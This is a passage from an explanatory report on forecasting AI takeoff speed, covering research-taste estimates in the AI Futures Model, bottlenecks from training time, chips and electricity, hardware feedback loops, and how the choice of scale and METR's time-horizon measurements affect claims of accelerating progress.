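The modellers ask whether progress could keep accelerating through better taste alone, with no further gains from coding and no extra compute. They call this a taste-only singularity. Let m be the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute. Since compute is fixed, taste grows in proportion to S^m, and the law of motion becomes

(dS/dt)/S = k · S^(m−β)

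where k is a constant. Growth accelerates if m is greater than β. This is the same condition as in the earlier models, except that m replaces λ, because the growth comes from better researchers rather than more of them.

Lifland's central values in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency makes taste 19% better, but the next doubling requires 24% more research effort and so takes about 5% longer.

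The modellers usually count doublings of research speed instead. With only taste improving, research speed doubles after 1/m, or about four, doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of research speed therefore changes the length of the next by a factor of

2^(β/m − 1) = 2^0.27 ≈ 1.2

The corresponding factor in the AI 2027 forecast was about 0.7. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, then four doublings (roughly the distance from the best human researcher to a superintelligent one) would take 15 months with the old factor and 32 months with the new one.

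The AI 2027 forecasters' central case changed from accelerating growth to slowing growth in their new model, mostly because they re-estimated the rate at which AI's research taste improves. In AI 2027, they based that rate on a guess about how long people would take to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. In the new model, they based it on how fast AI had crossed the human range in other skills. They made both estimates before anyone had observed a takeoff.

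The new result is also close to the threshold. If the best researchers had 5.3 times the median researcher's taste, instead of 3.7 times, m would equal β. The eight researchers in the earlier survey gave median answers of 3.25 for taste alone and 6.25 for all skills together, so a different reading of the survey could change the outcome.

### What the model forecast in December 2025

To allow for this uncertainty, the modellers ran many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges they thought plausible. With Lifland's ranges, 38% of the simulations produced a taste-only singularity. In 17%, growth accelerated at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast.

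| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | about 2 years |

More simulations reached superintelligence within three years than produced a singularity. In this model, unlike in the AI 2027 forecast, a company's stock of chips grows during takeoff, so ability can rise quickly even if better research taste alone would not sustain the acceleration.

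Lifland shortened the forecast because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing chips, making them and expanding the wider economy. He also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to move into research that requires less compute. He thought unknown mistakes in the model would, on balance, make takeoff slower, but gave the other considerations more weight. These adjustments reduce the median from about five years to two, based on factors that are not in the model's equations.

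Kokotajlo made similar adjustments, which gave him a median of about 1.5 years. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on when AI would automate coding, and thought disagreements over how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the inputs.

In the model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the modellers assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding probably also improves quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure that the link is real. Later automation could instead make takeoff faster, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

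The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The inputs that matter most for takeoff fall between measurement and judgement:

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Taste slope | Measurements of AI's progress in other tasks, which the modellers applied to taste by judgement |
| Gap between median and top researchers | Small surveys of researchers' opinions |
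| Taste of an Automated Coder when it first arrives | Judgement |
| Benefit of unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a hundredfold range |

The takeoff forecast is most sensitive to the taste slope, so testing AI's research taste directly could improve the forecast more than collecting further data on coding.

### Testing AI's research taste

The first revisions in 2026 were mainly about coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, evidence about research taste began to affect the model too, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) drew on a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to the evaluation's preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equals expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

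Lifland responded by raising his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his multiplier for the best researchers from 3.7 to 4. The evaluation also influenced his co-author Brendan Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because his slope was already higher. The table scales Lifland's December value of m to match each pair of estimates and keeps β at 0.315.

| Estimates | Taste slope | Median-to-top multiplier | m | Change in each doubling time of research speed |
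|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the evaluation | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.248 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

On these figures, the three colleagues disagree about whether better taste alone would sustain an acceleration, although their estimates are fairly close. The same revision also corrected for the time it takes to train new models, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all the modellers thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

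Another test from August was less favourable to AI's taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked their choices against the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human expert would score 77%. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the whole gap between the model and the human estimate.

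The two results are compatible if AI has better taste on questions whose answers can be checked. Developers can train a model on the outcomes of past experiments, but establishing whether a research direction was worth pursuing is much harder. Research taste in the AI Futures Model covers both kinds of judgement. If AI improves at one much faster than at the other, the P-Zero result may make the taste slope look too steep.

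*TASTE* may also underrate AI. A commenter on the paper worked out that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used little reasoning and had no web search. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

A more basic difficulty is that the experts' initial preferences matched very poorly. Baig and colleagues reached the 77% figure only after the judges had discussed their differences and the researchers had kept just the judgements made with strong confidence. The AI Futures Model ranks all researchers on one scale of taste. If experts cannot agree which of two proposals is better, forecasters will struggle to establish where an AI stands on that scale, let alone how fast it is rising.

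## The case that training time, chips and energy set the pace

An AI with excellent research taste would still have to wait for its experiments to finish. François Chollet and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel both think an AI cannot find out by thought alone which of its ideas work. It needs feedback from the world, which takes time to collect however intelligent the AI is. If they are right, elapsed time, chips and electricity could set the speed of a takeoff even when good ideas are plentiful.

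### Steps that have to happen in order

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and each round would have to wait for the previous one. AI research faces the same constraint, because some of the computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but making each experiment finish sooner requires something like faster chips.

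A developer also cannot avoid this sequence by testing every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

Trammell therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology to the law of motion, meaning the tools that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that organises teams of AI agents is one example. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.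 Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of such tools, but an AI workforce could grow much faster than any human one. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies to AI research. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

AI research happens inside data centres, so it depends less on feedback from the physical world than most other work does. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) builds on this, arguing that if AI first becomes superhuman at AI research, it can look for learning methods that need far fewer examples. Such methods tend to work in new fields too. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also handles images, sound and robot control. Forethought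 calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, but Forethought expects competition to make them less resistant.

Forethought expects a lack of suitable data to slow AI research in two ways. Developers now improve training data largely by drawing on human experts, who cannot supply examples of superhuman work. AI also learned current research methods from millions of human-written pages, and no comparable body of writing will exist for the methods it invents. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that the problems would not stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion.

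That reasoning is valid for proportional delays but not for fixed ones. Suppose the steps of a takeoff last 12, 6, 3 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the total rises to 36 months and each step still takes half as long as the last. If every step instead takes one extra month, the steps last 13, 7, 4, 2.5 months and so on. Every step then takes more than a month, so the total grows without limit as steps are added.

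### Generation time

Ord analyses how fixed delays affect an intelligence explosion. He uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for the time one cycle of self-improvement takes. The law of motion omits this quantity and treats progress as continuous, as though each tiny software gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, researchers have to improve a training method and train a new model with it before they have a better AI for the next round.

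Suppose ability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². If growth is continuous, ability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the AI instead improves in steps, adding A² at the end of each unit of time, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but ability is finite at every date because only a limited number of steps come before it and each adds a finite amount.

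Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth, therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. He proves that it happens if, and only if, the loop meets two conditions:

- The Zeno condition: turns get shorter so quickly that their total length is finite. In symbols, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞, where Tₙ is the length of turn n.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains eventually add up to more than any fixed amount. In symbols, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞, where ΔAₙ is the ability gained on turn n.

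Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the turns last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5 and the first million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so growth cannot be singular however much each turn achieves. If the length of turn n shrinks only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, all the turns together take about 100 years. Ability then becomes infinite within that time, even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

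In the law of motion with a constant β, any growth faster than exponential must become infinite in finite time. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. Some continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce growth that outruns every exponential but remains finite at all times. Such equations are rare, but if the loop has a minimum duration, all growth faster than exponential stays finite in this way. Ord considers this the default outcome because he thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

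### A loop with a minimum length

Consider a loop that takes six months at first. Each turn makes AI research 25% faster, so the next turn takes 20% less time. The turns last 6, 4.8, 3.84 and 3.07 months, and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into

6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months

Now suppose that no turn can take less than one month. After eight turns, which take about 25 months, the loop lasts almost exactly one month and stops getting shorter. The table compares the two cases, with the starting research speed set to 1.

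| Months from the start | Research speed with no minimum | Research speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 29 | 28 | 15 |
| 29.9 | 265 | 15 |
| 30 | infinite | 18 |
| 42 | – | 265 |
| 54 | – | 3,850 |

The cases are identical for two years, so an observer could not tell them apart by growth alone. After that, the loop with a minimum settles into exponential growth of nearly fifteenfold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold a year at the original six-month pace.

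Ord finds a course of this kind plausible and divides it into phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
1. AI does more and more of the research and drives generation times down towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. AI does all the research and generation time can fall no further. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
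3. AI approaches a ceiling on ability and growth levels off.

Exponential growth in the second phase depends on the assumption that each turn of the loop keeps raising ability by the same percentage. If each turn adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear. Once the loop stops getting shorter, growth can accelerate only if the gains per turn get larger, which depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

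A minimum generation time does not guarantee a slow takeoff either. Suppose that each generation of AI takes three months, and that the first doubles ability while the next three multiply it by 4, 16 and 256. After a year, ability has risen almost 33,000-fold. The doubling time has fallen from three months to 11 days, which could be mistaken for a shorter generation time. Ord warns against inferring generation times from doubling times and suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. He also notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of AI progress every year, even without further acceleration.

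The minimum time depends on the kind of improvement. Ord estimates that AI might redesign a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, in seconds. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. An AI that only redesigns its own scaffold probably soon runs out of worthwhile changes, so being able to redesign it in seconds does not make the whole process that fast.

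### Can training runs get shorter?

For software, the slowest part of the loop is usually training a new model. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation of a software explosion, the first doubling typically takes about 11 days. At that rate, software would double about eight times during a three-month training run. Developers could apply some of the improvements to existing models, for example by running them more efficiently, but the rest would have to wait for a new model.

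In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use better algorithms to shorten training runs. Suppose training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. A developer could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. They add that companies choose how long to train, and that it makes sense to finish early when progress is so fast that models soon become outdated. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. They accept, however, that methods without long training runs might fail, and that developers might be unable to keep shortening runs without giving up too much progress.

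Davidson estimated how much retraining would delay acceleration in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumed that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of the training run, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two. Retraining therefore slows the fastest forecasts most. At the median values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the pace doubles only after about 20 doublings, so one more would make little difference.

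This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If AI takes over research suddenly, the first runs are still long and the delay is greater. Davidson built a simple spreadsheet model of that case, in which software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before capability becomes infinite.

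| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run lasts 30 days | Retraining, first run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Forecasters who expect a takeoff within months therefore need to explain why training runs will already be short when it begins, or how AI can improve enough without retraining.

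Davidson's calculation and Ord's theorem are compatible. Every version of the model in the table eventually reaches infinity because Davidson set no minimum on training time. Ord expects training time to reach a limit that developers cannot lower, which would end singular growth early. The practical importance of this limit depends on how much progress developers can make before reaching it. Cutting a 90-day run to one day would take about six and a half doublings of efficiency, out of the 20 available if software can improve a millionfold. Developers would also have to spread the training over enough chips at once, which they can do only to a limited extent because some computations have to happen in order. Davidson acknowledged that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training did not divide up well.

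In August 2026, the AI Futures Project corrected its model to account for training time. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs instead of applying each software improvement immediately, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, also allowed for delays that nobody has thought of yet. In a random quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The length of six months is a judgement, but he added the minimum because the model had left out something as basic as training time.

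### Chips and electricity

Delays in getting equipment and grid connections are a bigger obstacle to adding compute than money is. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, largely data centres, than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency's presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The agency reports that new data centres are held up by years-long delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit.

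The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple. Despite booming investment, the agency considers faster growth less likely than before because of bottlenecks. In November 2026 it put the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, according to the news site Asianet Newsable. Reaching that level would require growth of about 16% a year from 2025, slower than the nearly 20% recorded that year.

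Projects with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term.

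Some American developers are avoiding the queue by burning gas on site. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, and that the agency expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. The projected growth in demand to 1,000 terawatt-hours equals about 59 gigawatts running continuously, so on-site gas could supply between a quarter and almost half of the growth if it also ran continuously. But this relieves only one shortage, since turbines are also scarce and the data centres still need chips.

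These figures understate the growth of computing power, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Even so, physical supply grows much more slowly than software efficiency. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language model software doubles every six months. If that continues, software will become about a thousand times as efficient over the five years in which AI data centres triple their electricity use.

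Even when power and chip packaging are scarce, a developer can run better software on the chips it already has. In the law of motion, the stock of compute affects how fast software improves, but not whether progress accelerates. With λ = 0.6, a developer with half as many chips improves its software about two thirds as fast. If takeoff lasts a few months, equipment ordered on the first day would probably arrive too late to help, so energy and chip supply matter mainly because they determine how many chips the developer has at the start. They matter more if takeoff lasts several years, or if software research needs more and more compute for experiments.

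### Hardware as part of the loop

The argument so far takes the supply of chips as given, but AI could also help to design and build them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more of them. For each loop, r is the number of times output doubles when the total input so far doubles, and the threshold for acceleration is again 1.

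| Loop | r | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start their estimate for chip technology from an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. They lower it to 3 because they assume human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, then double it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models. They then cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone by then, and somewhat further because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

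In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

When loops run together, their r values are added. A software loop with an r of 0.7 would fizzle out alone, but would accelerate if work on chips contributed another 0.4. This weakens the sceptical argument that software research by itself gets harder too quickly. The values also tend to be high or low together. If extra intelligence does little for research, for example, all three loops are weaker. If the loops' chances of accelerating were independent, the probability that at least one would accelerate would be 96.5%, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give about 90% for the three combined. They call their paper a rough research note,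 and their percentages leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress.

Progress can also accelerate without a fast takeoff, because it accelerates whenever each doubling takes less time than the last, even if the first takes years. The loops with the strongest returns also have long generation times, because they require building factories and installing machines. Suppose the first doubling of chip production takes three years and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take more than seven years. Hardware loops make eventual acceleration more likely, but they do little to support a forecast of superintelligence within months.

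In the 2026 economy-wide model by Davidson and colleagues, advances in one research field speed up progress in others. Better AI software could help chip designers, for example, and better chips let developers run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research. Together, these effects can make growth explosive even if no single field could do so alone. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

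In the model's simulation, a singularity arrives within six years. Ord's theorem gives a reason not to take that date literally, since a singularity would require the time for each loop to shrink toward zero. If a chip factory took three years to build, for example, the production loop could run only twice in six years, however strong its returns. The condition for acceleration is more robust than the date, because the growth rate can still rise a long way even if each generation takes some minimum time.

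The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's work on hardware. Halstead allows for it by capping each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. He thinks automated hardware research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

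## Whether 'exponentially harder' means the same on every scale

Forecasters who agree on all the facts about AI progress can still disagree about whether gains are getting exponentially harder, because intelligence has no standard unit. Each forecaster has to choose a scale, and difficulty that rises steeply on one scale may not do so on another.

### Chess ratings and playing strength

Ord illustrates the problem with chess. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of describing contests, every player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. If we ignore draws, a player twice as strong as an opponent wins two games out of three. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, adjusted by some arbitrary constants:

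Elo rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

Each doubling of strength adds about 120 points, whatever the player's level.

Chess programs gained about 47 Elo points a year after they overtook the best humans. That is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in strength, at about 31% a year. Between 2006 and 2020 the leading program's rating rose by 23%, while its strength rose 44-fold.

Whether improvements look exponentially harder also depends on the choice of scale. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, cites experiments with the board game Hex, in which a program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. If the ratio of two programs' strengths is defined as their odds of winning, strength is therefore proportional to compute, and each extra unit of strength takes the same amount of compute. But each gain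 of 120 Elo points takes twice as much compute as the one before.

### The same research on three scales

The table shows six AI systems, each of which takes twice as much research to develop as the one before. All three scales rank the systems in the same order.

| System | Research needed to develop it from the previous one | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
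| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| T | 8 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| U | 16 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| **Research cost per point** | | doubles at each step | always 1 | halves at each step |

On scale 1, gains get exponentially harder. On scale 2, ability rises in proportion to research, and on scale 3, each point takes less research than the last. The developers do the same work and produce the same systems in all three cases. The MTAIR project classes gains as "strongly increasingly difficult" if their difficulty grows at least exponentially, so this sequence fits that category only on scale 1.

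Forecasters can avoid the problem by comparing the research each system does with the research its successor requires, since neither amount depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

The parameter β in the law of motion depends on the scale too. Tadepalli points out that the level of technology "has no natural units", so data on progress cannot determine β alone. Suppose a modeller replaces A with its square. Each doubling of the old measure is now two doublings of the new one, so β halves. The number of doublings in research capacity per doubling of A also halves, so the ratio between the two, which determines whether growth accelerates, stays the same. So β values of 2.4 for technology across the economy and 0.25 for AI software do not show that ideas get harder to find ten times as fast in the economy as in AI.

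### What a change of scale leaves alone

The calendar time between two named milestones does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If an AI that can do all of a company's coding arrives in March 2028 and one that can do all its research arrives in March 2029, the gap is one year on every scale.

This works only if the milestones describe what an AI can do. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, and that distance depends on the scale. Suppose the median chess player is rated 1500 and the best is rated 2850. On the Elo scale, the threshold is 5550. If we measure the distances in strength instead, the threshold is only three times the best player's strength, or a rating of about 3040. The best program of 2020 was far above 3040 but far below 5550.

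Most changes of scale also preserve whether growth is singular. Ord calls two scales "similar" if ability can grow without limit on one only when it does so on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity on a certain date, the other does too. A percentage score isn't similar to either, because it can't go above 100. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may be only exponential or linear on a similar one.

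### Growth laws

With compute fixed, the law of motion is dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1+λ−β. Growth is exponential if p is 1, and A reaches infinity in finite time if p is above 1. Ord's example, dA/dt = kA log A, falls between these two. The table compares these cases, assuming that the first doubling takes one year and that A starts at 2 in the A log A case.

| Law | Length of first four doublings, in years | Doublings after 4 years | Doublings after 10 years | Date of infinite ability |
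|---|---|---|---|---|
| kA | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 | never |
| kA log A | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | 15 | 1,023 | never |
| kA^1.1 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 | 4.5 | 16 | 14.9 years |
| kA² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | – | – | 2 years |

When ability A grows at the rate kA log A, the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. This growth is double-exponential, meaning the logarithm of ability grows exponentially.

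Ord gives an example of how AI research might follow the A log A law. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this law in 2003 because it doesn't imply infinite knowledge in a finite world. But a little duplication of work, or a slight rise in difficulty, could easily make growth depart from this law.

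Rising growth rates alone do not show which law holds. After ten years, ability has doubled 1,023 times under kA log A and 16 times under kA^1.1, but only under kA^1.1 does it become infinite, five years later. Ord also considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting level within a year but would still be finite on every later date.

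### How METR measures time horizons

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon as their scale for AI ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

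probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take humans, and the model usually finishes much faster.

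Hilton noticed that this is almost the formula for the chance of winning a chess game, with the task as the opponent. When s is 1, the probability of success is h/(h+t), which is also the probability that a player of strength h beats a player of strength t. The fitted values of s for AI models ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the time horizon behaves like strength in chess, and its logarithm behaves like an Elo rating. If the horizon doubles every six months, progress is exponential when measured by the horizon and linear when measured by its logarithm.

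Hours may also be a poor unit for some kinds of difficulty. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* casts doubt on whether a time cost can sensibly express how hard it was to discover the laws of electromagnetism. Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks.

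### Are the doublings getting shorter?

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated how quickly the best models' time horizon doubles.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
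| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times have shortened in recent years, which looks like faster-than-exponential growth but could have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer expand so fast.

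The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new set lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. If it systematically misjudged how long these tasks take, it could have misjudged the recent acceleration too. *BRIDGE* (2026) used AI models' performance on tasks to predict how long the tasks take people, and found a doubling time of about six months.

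Results for the best models are also sensitive to the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When the analyst changed all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved. The added successes made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its midpoint to shorter tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths may also have inflated the 12-hour figure, and one rough correction would cut it by about 30%. An error of that size is only about half a doubling, so it hardly affects the average pace over several years, but it could create or hide a bend at the end of the trend.

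METR's data do not yet favour a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is a curve of that kind. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton argued that these measurements justify giving a faster-than-exponential fit no more than about 5% weight. A forecaster from the AI Futures Project replied that the data barely distinguish the two possibilities and that the project's reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth are conceptual.

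The AI Futures Model's forecasts depend heavily on a parameter, d, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If d is 0.92 and other progress is steady, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings take 12.5 times as long as the first. If d is 1, the horizon never becomes infinite. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1, with the other settings at their defaults, moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR notes that the same parameter can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

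Nobody can measure d precisely enough to choose between such dates. Over five doublings, which multiply the horizon by 32, a d of 0.92 shortens the total time by 15% compared with a d of 1. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, a wider spread than that 15%.

### The argument from an infinite horizon

An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives the best-known reason to expect doubling times to shorten. An AI that could do every task human experts can, with at least an 80% chance of success, would have an infinite 80% horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so it must grow faster than exponentially before such an AI arrives.

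The argument gives little indication of when the acceleration begins, and it assumes that such an AI is coming. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that one could equally conclude that AI is not on course for superintelligence. An AI could also surpass people at every length of task without an infinite horizon, because people fail more often on longer tasks too. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours for their human participants, but thought this was artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

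Another objection is that small errors accumulate. Suppose an AI has a fixed chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake. If that chance is 99%, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. The horizon rises to 693 hours at 99.9% and becomes infinite only at 100%.

The same numbers illustrate Ord's caution about this measure. The last step raises reliability by only a tenth of a percentage point but makes the time horizon infinite. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from how physicists describe an object and disappears when they describe it differently. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR sets. It might still be poor at learning from few examples, learning on the job or original thought, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less compute. So even a truly vertical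 line on METR's graph would not show that intelligence had become infinite, or that AI had overtaken people at research.

Another argument for shorter doublings is that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may require a bigger improvement than going from one-week to ten-week tasks, because anyone who can plan and correct a week's work already has most of the skills needed for longer projects. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds this plausible but warns against assuming that AI resembles people. A week's trial predicts fairly well how a person will do in a job, whereas AI models can already pass many such trials for jobs they can't do.

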